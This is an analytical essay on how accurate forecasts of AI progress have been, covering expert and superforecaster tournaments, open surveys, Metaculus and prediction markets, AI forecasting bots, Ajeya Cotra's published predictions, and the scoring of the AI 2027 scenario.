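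In both fields, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. The AI experts may have known more about their subject, but people who choose to work on a technology may also tend to be optimistic about it. Four AI results are too few to determine which explanation is right.

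The experts did better on the AI questions alone, so a tie over all 38 questions doesn't mean that experts and superforecasters are equally good at predicting AI. Many of the other questions did little to separate the groups because they were about unlikely events, such as attacks with biological or nuclear weapons, that didn't happen. If one person gives such an event 1% and another gives it 4%, their Brier scores differ by less than 0.002.

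Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This result is compatible with Tetlock's earlier finding that experts did no better than well-informed professionals from other fields. Superforecasters are also well-informed people answering questions outside their own fields, and they tied with the experts here.

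### Simple baselines and the gain from pooling

Individual participants did not beat the no-change baseline or trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the mix of questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and others were about slow-moving quantities that kept following their existing trends.

When events are unlikely and the sample is small, a forecaster who is better than the no-change baseline can still lose to it more often than not. Suppose 20 independent events each have a 3% chance of happening. A forecaster who knows this gives each one 3%, while the baseline in effect gives each one 0%. There is a 54% chance that none of the events will happen, in which case the baseline gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the forecaster narrowly loses with 0.0009. If one event happens, the forecaster wins with about 0.048 against 0.050.

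People forecast slow-moving quantities less accurately when they adjust a good trend for reasons that turn out not to matter. Tetlock's experts made a similar mistake when they overestimated the chance of political change.

The no-change baseline did well overall, but not on AI. It would have kept benchmark scores at their 2022 levels, and AI did much better than most participants expected, so anyone who predicted even a slight improvement was closer to the result. The baseline's good overall result must therefore come from the other subjects. We can't tell from the overall result whether extending the trend would also have beaten people on AI.

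The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change baseline, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation.

Pooling forecasts helps when people err in different directions. Suppose the right answer is 70, and five people say 40, 50, 60, 80 and 90. Their median of 60 is off by 10, while their individual answers are off by 18 on average. If they instead say 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50, the median is off by 30, and so are the individual answers on average. Pooling gains nothing in this case because everyone is wrong in the same direction. The same thing seems to have happened with AI forecasts in 2022. A reader who consults many commentators runs the same risk if those commentators have all read the same articles and talked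 to the same people.

The organisers had also hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term warnings deserved more trust. They sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the short-term scores support neither people who fear a catastrophe from AI nor people who dismiss the idea.

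The groups differed more sharply on whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent AI, will have said by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### LEAP's forecasts so far

Two of LEAP's short-term forecasts quickly began to look too low. The first came from a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, and concerned the highest score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% by the time the institute published the forecasts, almost five years ahead of the median forecast.

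A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that this part of the benchmark had only 15 problems. When LEAP asked the question, the best four models had each solved one, or about 7%, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 later solved five. The top score therefore rose about fivefold, but the number of problems that at least one model had solved rose only from three to five.

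The comment is a good reason not to treat the jump as a measure of AI progress in general. It doesn't excuse the forecast, though, because the question was about the score. With 15 problems, each one solved adds nearly 7 percentage points, so panellists should have expected sudden jumps and given wide ranges.

The other forecast concerned METR's time horizon, the measure of task length on which Schrittwieser's prediction proved correct. LEAP used a stricter version, which requires a model to succeed 80% of the time instead of half. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had reached 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research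 Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

That result had already passed the public's forecast and covered more than four fifths of the increase the experts expected, with over seven months to go. The experts' median implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. At the four-month doubling time that Anthropic reported for the 50% version, 1.5 hours in April would become more than six by the end of December. So the experts appear to have predicted slower growth than the recent trend. Their forecast could still prove right, because the deadline is December 31. METR also tests models at irregular intervals, so a sudden jump partly reflects when it published.

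These two cases are also weaker evidence about the panel's overall accuracy than they seem. Both questions are about the highest result achieved by a certain date. A new model can show within weeks that a forecast was too low, but nobody can be sure that a forecast was too high until the deadline. The earliest results from such questions will therefore make forecasters look too cautious, even if their errors are evenly balanced. Forecasters don't always fall far short. In an open survey about AI in 2025, the median forecast for a cybersecurity benchmark was 20 percentage points too low, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes this as an exception.

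Asking the same people again also shows whether they change their minds. In its first survey, LEAP asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. It repeated the question nine months later. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose almost twice as much, which halved the gap between the two groups.

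On one question, superforecasters even expected faster progress than experts. The question was when a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. In 2022, superforecasters were more sceptical than experts on all four of the AI questions above. They may have learned from the results since then, although LEAP's superforecasters are not necessarily the people who took part in the tournament.

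LEAP doesn't yet seem to have an overall accuracy score. The institute's newest accuracy results, from July 2026, are for AI systems that make forecasts. These systems have probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's regularly updated set of forecasting questions, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Its author, who works with an AI forecasting company, adds that parity here means "statistically indistinguishable", so neither side has been shown to be better. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes the same analysis as a comparison with superforecasters. If the finding holds, future panels could include an AI system as an extra forecaster or as a tougher baseline than trend extrapolation. But a good score on general questions doesn't show that these systems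 can predict AI progress well.

### Benchmarks and the questions that matter

All four AI results in the tournament's table were test scores or a contest medal, and both of LEAP's early results were benchmarks. Benchmarks are convenient for forecasters because they produce a number on a known date, but a model can do much better on programming problems without making anyone's work noticeably faster. A commentator who writes that AI will change offices or schools could therefore object that benchmark scores have little to do with her claim.

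*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this objection. It found that experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they had different views of how very capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Two economists could therefore agree on every benchmark score for the next five years and still make very different predictions about jobs and growth.

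LEAP asks about investment, electricity use, the adoption of AI and its effects on society, as well as capabilities. In the early surveys, for example, the median expert predicted that self-driving cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, and that 15% of adults would use AI for companionship every day. In a later one, the median expert expected people with up to a year's experience to remain about 7% of new hires at 15 large technology companies. These forecasts are much closer to what columnists write about than forecasts of benchmark results are. But their outcomes will be known slowly, while benchmark results arrive every few weeks, so for several years benchmarks will be over-represented among the panel's scored forecasts.

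Murphy and colleagues also plan to identify the panellists who are most accurate in the short run and see what they expect in the long run. This could give an early indication of whose views on jobs or growth to trust. In the tournament, however, short-term accuracy had no clear relationship with beliefs about risks in 2100. The method may work better over five years than over 75, and LEAP's repeated surveys should eventually show whether it does.

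When no statistic captures a subject, LEAP sometimes uses its own panel's judgment to settle the forecast. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid version, AI would write prize-worthy novels and finish years of research in days or weeks. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress.

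The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would have answered 23%, even if she saw no chance of a majority choosing it. LEAP's question about AGI avoids this problem by asking for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. This is a probability, but it concerns what a group of experts will believe about AI, which may not match what AI can do.

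## Open surveys and forecasting platforms on AI

LEAP recruited its experts and paid them for their time. Open surveys and forecasting platforms let anyone take part, but most participants already follow AI closely. They are therefore similar to the people who write and read AI commentary, except that they give numerical forecasts, face deadlines and are scored.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

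AI Digest, a website that explains AI, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran a survey about what would happen in AI in 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. About three weeks in, OpenAI announced o3, which did far better than earlier models on some of the tests the survey asked about.

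The organisers promoted the survey on X, in their newsletter and through people they knew. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results, reports that 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, though four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction, above 10%. Epoch AI considers these views fairly common among people who work on AI safety. A few respondents were well-known forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra, who came third.

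| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
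| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk level rises | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| Its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level rises | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| Its persuasion risk level rises | Medium | 40% chance | No answer |
| Its model autonomy risk level rises | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

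On RE-Bench, the code that a model starts with scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. The forecast was very close to the result, although the result covers only five of the seven tasks. OSWorld's maintainers revised most of its tasks in July, so people were forecasting scores on a somewhat different test from the one used to settle the question.

The FrontierMath forecast looks like the best in the table, but its accuracy depended heavily on when people answered. Epoch AI says the median forecast was about 30 points too low before o3 and about 10 points too high afterwards, which puts the two medians near 11% and 51%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people on the survey's leaderboard made their predictions before o3 and 275 made them after. The accurate figure of 40% came from combining the predictions of people who hadn't heard the news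 with those of people who overreacted to it. If the survey had closed in mid-December, its FrontierMath forecast would have been as bad as any in the table.

On Cybench, the organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already tested OpenAI's o1 and got 45%. Some respondents also expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3, but that score allowed five attempts at each problem, and Binksmith and colleagues accepted only scores from a single attempt. Anyone who used 71.7% as a baseline therefore started too high, which may be one reason the median forecast overshot.

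Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. About 77% of the ranges across the seven numerical questions contained it, which is very good calibration. The figure was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and only 58% for revenue. However, fewer than two in five respondents gave a usable range on any question, and those who did may be more careful than the rest.

### Revenue, risk and public opinion

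The most striking error was in the forecast of annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve), where the actual total was almost double the median forecast. Part of the error came from the starting figure shown to respondents, $4.7 billion, which included an August 2024 number for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same multiple of $6.4 billion would have been about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the error.

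Most of the rest looks like a failure to extend the trend far enough. The survey's notes showed OpenAI's revenue growing from $1.3 billion to $3.6 billion in ten months, and Anthropic's from $100 million to a projected $1 billion in about fifteen. At those rates, they would have reached about $18 billion and $6 billion by the end of 2025, or roughly $25 billion together. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would only double or triple in a year. It grew almost fivefold, so even extrapolating the trend would have given too low a figure. Epoch AI remarks that the respondents were probably more bullish about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else, and they still underestimated it.

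Respondents, by contrast, overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. The median respondent expected the share naming computers or advancing technology to more than quadruple, but it rose only slightly. A forecast of no change would have been much closer. Epoch AI suspects that many people simply picked a small round number, and compares the error to the economists' complaint that technologists overrate the importance of their own technology.

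The results on risk depend on one disputed answer. OpenAI rated its models from low to critical in four areas, and the survey asked whether each rating would rise. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its system and dropped persuasion, and in May Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks couldn't be settled either. Epoch AI still counts it as a yes in its final table, because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old definition of high risk. If we treat the survey medians as forecasts, their Brier score is 0.26 with that question, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, and 0.14 without it.

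Epoch AI concludes that the respondents were mostly right about benchmarks but had mixed results on real-world effects. It suggests that they had better benchmark data to extrapolate from. They also worked in AI and probably knew more about test scores than about Gallup polls. Real-world effects depend partly on decisions by customers, voters and companies, and a company could void a question by rewriting the document that the question relied on.

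The contrast between the Cybench and revenue forecasts is smaller when we compare how much of the actual rise people expected, which was 57% for Cybench and 44% for revenue. This comparison is fairer because a percentage score can't go above 100, which limits how far a forecast can fall short, while revenue has no ceiling.

The good benchmark forecasts are also weak evidence about when AI will match people at everything. The AI Futures Project noted that the median respondent expected this in 2030, and that roughly correct benchmark forecasts would "naively indicate" that the world is on track for it. But respondents who expected it later than 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, and the difference was small enough to be chance, so the benchmark results don't favour either view.

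### The 2026 survey

The organisers repeated the exercise for 2026, and entries closed on January 25. The new survey covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift" (how much AI increases what people can do). Its questions won't have final answers until the end of the year.

Manifold hosts markets on several of the same questions, and two of them show how the new survey tries to avoid the old one's problems. *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses an index that combines 37 benchmarks, so no single test can decide the answer, and the rules cover what happens if Epoch AI changes its method. *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* replaces the Gallup question, to which hardly anyone gave the relevant answer, with a poll that asks Americans directly about AI. Net sentiment is the share who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks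 minus the share who think the opposite.

### Carlini's overconfident readers

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, thought that people who talk about AI were too sure of themselves and too vague to be proved wrong. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) asked readers of his website roughly 30 questions about 2027 and 2030, ranging from whether they would be able to buy a robot to do their laundry to what the leading AI companies would be worth. Readers answered half of the questions with a probability and the rest with a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini promised to remind them of their answers every January until 2030.

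Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, could detect overconfidence in readers' forecasts before the results were known. For one question, readers estimated what share of human competitors the best AI system would beat in a programming contest, each giving a range they claimed to be 90% sure of. The ranges were so narrow and so spread out that no possible answer would fall inside more than half of them, so at least half of the readers had to be wrong.

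Suppose five people give ranges of 40–60%, 55–75%, 70–85%, 80–95% and 90–99%. Any answer falls inside two of these ranges at most, so at least three people will be wrong. We can't tell which three until the answer is known, and any one of them might be an excellent forecaster. But if the same thing happens on question after question, as Carlini reports, the group must be overconfident, because a reader with no idea of the answer could have written 0–100% and been certain to be right.

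Carlini found this overconfidence both among people who expected AGI soon and among those who thought language models would never be useful. It resembles the overconfidence of Tetlock's experts but seems to conflict with the good calibration in the AI Digest survey. Differences between the two surveys could explain this. AI Digest's respondents were forecasting one year ahead, rather than at least two years ahead like Carlini's readers. They also had recent figures in front of them, could choose not to give a range, and were asked for 80% ranges, which are less demanding than Carlini's 90% ranges. If longer horizons are the main reason, we should trust a commentator's certainty about 2030 even less than her certainty about next year.

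### How Metaculus pools its forecasts

Surveys usually collect one answer from each person, but Metaculus users can change their forecasts for as long as a question stays open. For yes-or-no questions, the site publishes the Community Prediction, a median of everyone's current forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. Without the weighting, a forecast that someone made a year ago and forgot about would count as much as one made yesterday. For numerical questions, users submit a whole probability distribution, and the site averages these.

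Pooling forecasts works well across Metaculus as a whole. According to the site, its Community Prediction would have ranked among the top ten users over every two-year period since 2016. Its record on AI is more contested. Metaculus staff once analysed all the AI questions that had been settled by then, 64 yes-or-no and 88 numerical. That analysis is now too old to show much about how the site has handled recent progress, but the argument it was part of is still useful for interpreting Brier scores.

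A separate analysis of some of Metaculus's AI questions found a Brier score of 0.237 and called the site's performance "near chance". Metaculus replied that the score over all 64 yes-or-no questions was 0.207. A second method, which gave more weight to users with good records and made the pooled forecast more extreme, scored 0.182. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, and picking probabilities at random would have scored 0.33 on average.

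Metaculus also argued that a score of 0.207 might be about as good as anyone could get. A perfectly calibrated forecast scores worse than 0.207, on average, on any question where the true chance is between about 30% and 70%. The staff simulated outcomes as if the community's probabilities had been exactly right, and the score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

Metaculus was right that a score of 0.207 is better than flipping a coin, but a coin is easy to beat, as it was in the studies of political pundits. About 70% of the questions on the site's main feed resolve no. If the AI questions followed the same pattern, someone who knew nothing about AI and said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, almost the same as the community. The second method's 0.182 would still be an improvement on that, with a skill score of about 0.13. The simulation doesn't answer this objection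 either, because it tests calibration and not whether the community could tell likely events from unlikely ones.

The community did better on numerical questions. To score these, Metaculus in effect asked whether the result would fall below each possible value and averaged the Brier scores of all the answers. The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecaster who treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. That baseline is weak too, because few people would think an AI benchmark score as likely to fall to zero as to rise a little. The method that made forecasts more extreme did slightly worse than the community, at 0.103. Metaculus staff explained that the community had been overconfident on the numerical questions where it scored worst, and that making its forecasts more extreme increased the overconfidence.

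### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Kalshi and Polymarket, unlike Manifold, use real money. For someone following AI, markets have two practical advantages over an annual survey. Their prices move as soon as a company announces something, and they can show a full spread of possibilities instead of one middle answer. For example, the Manifold market on the Epoch index at one point gave a 62% chance of a top score of 170 or more in 2026, and an 11% chance that the top score would end between 160 and 165.

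Neither of the Manifold markets above has resolved yet, so we can't use them to judge how accurate such prices are. Two results would be too few anyway. For example, the online forecast that gave GPT-5 a 76% chance of appearing in 2024 has a Brier score of 0.58 because GPT-5 did not appear that year, but about a quarter of a well-calibrated forecaster's 76% predictions would also fail.

Hindustan Times reports that a developer behind the AI forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the site's history. Nobody could do that if Kalshi's prices had always been accurate. Winning traders get more attention than losing ones, however. The profits also came from markets on many subjects, so they don't show that prices on AI questions in particular are wrong. But they do suggest that a reader shouldn't treat a market price as definitive.

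### Forecasts made by AI systems

Preseen's trader relied on AI to make the forecasts. Such systems usually add software to an ordinary language model to make it search for news, look up how often similar events have happened and combine several attempts. They are also cheap. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance after five minutes, at a cost of $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on what the question meant.

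Metaculus has run the most careful comparison of AI systems with human forecasters. Between January and April 2026, ten of its professional forecasters, whom it selects for their records on the site, answered 99 of the questions that it also put to AI bots. Metaculus chose a team of ten bots by their scores on other questions. Choosing them by their scores on the shared questions would have let in some that were merely lucky. It then compared the two teams' pooled forecasts.

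The head-to-head score is based on the ratio of the probabilities the teams gave to what actually happened. A negative score means the bots did worse. If the professionals gave 50% to the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question, a score of −1.25 would mean the bots gave it 49.4%, and a score of −20 would mean they gave it 41%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
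| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The gap between the professionals and the pooled bots almost closed within a year, and the difference that remained in spring 2026 could easily be due to chance. Metaculus warns against calling this a tie, because the professionals could still be nearly five points ahead. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, so the bots got this close only by having their forecasts pooled. Results started to get worse once the pool grew beyond about ten bots, because the extra bots were less skilled.

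The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while the bots had an hour and a half and saw none of these. These differences put the bots at a disadvantage, although the professionals would presumably say that discussion is part of how they work.

Single models without the extra software are further behind. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that they could overtake its ordinary users' pooled forecast by April and its professionals by the middle of 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten, they were still approaching the ordinary users' forecast in May. The specialised systems improved faster. Humans took the top two places in the spring Metaculus Cup, an open contest of about fifty questions, and Preseen's system came third. During the summer contest, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win it. A bot did win on September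 5, and other bots came second and fifth. The users' forecast, which earns a Brier score of 0.72, is another case of forecasters underestimating AI, though it covers only one question.

### Good Judgment's objections

The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* says that AI forecasting models are "already on a par" with the best superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and owns the word as a trademark, disagrees. Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* points out that ForecastBench is the only leaderboard that compares AI systems with the company's superforecasters, who made their predictions for it two years ago. They answered none of the same questions as newer AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, confirmed this to Hatch.

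The lack of shared questions is a serious weakness. Comparing scores on different questions requires estimating how hard each set was, and a slight error in that estimate could create or hide a small difference between people and machines. Hatch wants a contest in which both have the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules. He says he has invited the leading AI companies to take part but has not had an answer.

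The Metaculus comparison meets most of these conditions, since both teams answered the same 99 questions. Hatch replies that Metaculus professionals aren't Good Judgment superforecasters, who work in teams and must have answered at least 100 forecasting questions before the company will consider them. That is true, but Good Judgment hasn't shown that its superforecasters would have done better on those 99 questions. Both the company and the start-ups on the other side have a commercial interest in the answer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also criticizes the Forecasting Research Institute for summing up superforecasters as "bullish" about AI beating their benchmark score when the institute's full report was more qualified.

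The best AI systems and the best people now seem too close to separate on ordinary forecasting questions. Astral Codex Ten quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two researchers sceptical of claims about superintelligence, as predicting that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events. They think some events are so unpredictable that skilled people already forecast them almost as well as possible. The results so far fit that view, but they also fit the view that AI will keep improving past the human level. Astral Codex Ten predicts that the next two years will show which view is right.

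### How little of this is about AI

The spring tournament covered 17 categories, including AI. Typical questions were about Tesla's car deliveries, the price of petrol and the month's global temperature ranking. Some of the AI questions were about what companies and governments would do, such as whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by March 15. Even if a fifth of the 99 shared questions had been about AI, that would be only about 20, far too few to show who predicts AI developments better.

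AI systems also seem to be weaker on conditional claims, which commentators often make, such as that companies will hire fewer graduates if they adopt agents. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago. The researchers thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

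Long-range questions about AI are even harder to check. Astral Codex Ten's author asked two AI systems how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI down, enforced by monitoring data centres. His allies are working towards such a treaty. The systems' estimates were 1% and 2.2%. He decided the question was too unusual for them and remained hopeful. He may be right, but he admits he rejected the forecasts the first time they conflicted with his views.

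Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice for most subjects, and two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved no. But a good general forecaster who applied it to AI benchmarks and revenue in 2025 would have made forecasts that were much too low.

Preseen is meanwhile trying to score news pundits' track records, according to Hindustan Times, so that its system can decide whose opinions to use.

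## Commentators who state probabilities, write scenarios or place bets

Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey for 2025, also writes essays about AI. A few other commentators argue in prose but commit to probabilities, dated scenarios or bets. If they forecast well, the problem with most commentary may be that nobody can check it, rather than that essayists forecast poorly. But people who volunteer to be checked may have been more careful to begin with, so their results may not show how well other essayists forecast.

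### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

Cotra entered her survey answers on December 13, 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3, and reviewed them in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She had been somewhat too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and far too low on revenue. She had expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined revenue of about $17 billion a year, and they reached about $30.5 billion. The survey's median was $16 billion, so her forecast was only slightly more accurate. She had multiplied the survey's starting figure, which was probably too low, by the growth she expected. A friend who looked into it told her that the true starting figure was about $6.4 billion, which would have raised her forecast to about $24 billion.

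She placed third, so her errors were small compared with other people's. Luck may also have helped, since the survey had only 11 questions and many depended on how fast language models would improve.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are a second test. In January, the longest METR time horizon (the length of tasks that a model completes half the time) was just under five hours. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15. By early March she thought this was much too conservative (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Her median implied that the horizon would double about every five months. If it doubled every four months, the pace Anthropic reported, it would reach nearly 40 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, had warned that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately, so her forecast may not have a clear outcome even though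 it specifies a number, a deadline and a source.

Cotra's median forecast for revenue was $110 billion. Another commentator, Benjamin Todd, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, so Cotra's forecast is likely to be too low for a second year. An arithmetic error may be part of the reason. She described $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times the baseline of $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion.

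Her forecast of 169 for the Epoch index is almost exactly the January record of 154 plus one year's growth at the recent rate of 15.5 points. If it comes true, she will have been right to trust the trend, but anyone who simply extended the trend would have done as well.

### Ten tasks at 80% and 20%

Cotra also described ten tasks that she thought AI couldn't yet do. She gave five of them about an 80% chance of being within reach by the end of 2026, and the five harder ones about 20%. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) reported on their status.

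| Area | Task at about 80% | August | Task at about 20% | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a new card game | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Not yet, but on track | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
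| Making games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The table is weaker evidence for that than it looks. If each task's chance of being achieved were the same in every week that it remained open, her probabilities would imply that AI had done about three of the five easier tasks by mid-August, and on average 0.6 of the five harder ones. She counted two or three of the easier tasks and at most one of the harder ones, which is almost exactly what she forecast. AI was improving all year, so we should expect more of the successes to come late in the year, which gives her conclusion some support,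 but ten tasks are too few to settle the matter.

Cotra will be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16, if four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones are done by December. The result for the maths paper alone could change her average score by 0.06. AI agents had found formally checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper unaided. She called the prediction ambiguous as worded and "beaten in spirit". She had no public example of the birthday party task, so she had to decide whether AI couldn't do it or nobody had bothered to try.

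Cotra delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, which made mistakes of their own. Fable's first answer was that AI had already made the four-minute film, but when she asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. She also points out a selection effect in her list. She chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

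Her January post ends with probabilities for four extreme outcomes in 2026, from near-full automation of AI research (10%) to an unrecoverable loss of control over AI (0.5%). If none of them happened that year, that would be almost no evidence of whether the probabilities are right. They are still more useful than a warning that such things "may" happen, because a reader can see how unlikely she thinks each one is.

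### AI 2027 as a forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues published AI 2027 in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose systems take over coding and then advance to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working things out in detail is valuable even if a particular version is unlikely.

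If a scenario makes ten independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. A detailed scenario is therefore almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so marking the whole of it true or false would be pointless. Nobody can give it a Brier score either, because its writers don't assign a probability to each claim.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how fast reality is moving compared with the AI 2027 scenario. A multiplier of 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. The paper calculates a multiplier for each of 15 quantitative predictions and groups the predictions into categories. Averages across the categories range from 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, depending on the method, and the paper summarizes this as roughly 65%.

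Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors prefer to average by category, which gives a lower figure, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power and they don't want one subject to dominate. Suppose the seven computing predictions were exactly on pace and the other eight, spread across four categories, were all at half pace. The average over predictions would be 73%, while the average over the five categories would be 60%.

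In the scenario, the takeoff runs from about 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing those times by the pace figure, 0.65, moves the takeoff to between 32 and 49 months, or from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. The authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they add some delay, which gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030. Todd cites a later update from the AI Futures Project that puts the pace at 70% to 90%. Part of any such rise could come from a change in how the predictions are averaged, so comparing the two figures requires knowing how each was calculated.

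### What the pace figure hides

Scoring a forecast with a pace multiplier turns every shortfall into a delay. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%. That prediction failed by the ordinary standard of a named threshold and a deadline, but in a pace calculation it is just one slow item among several. The State of AI Report says its misses tend to be about timing, and a pace calculation makes a similar idea part of the scoring rule.

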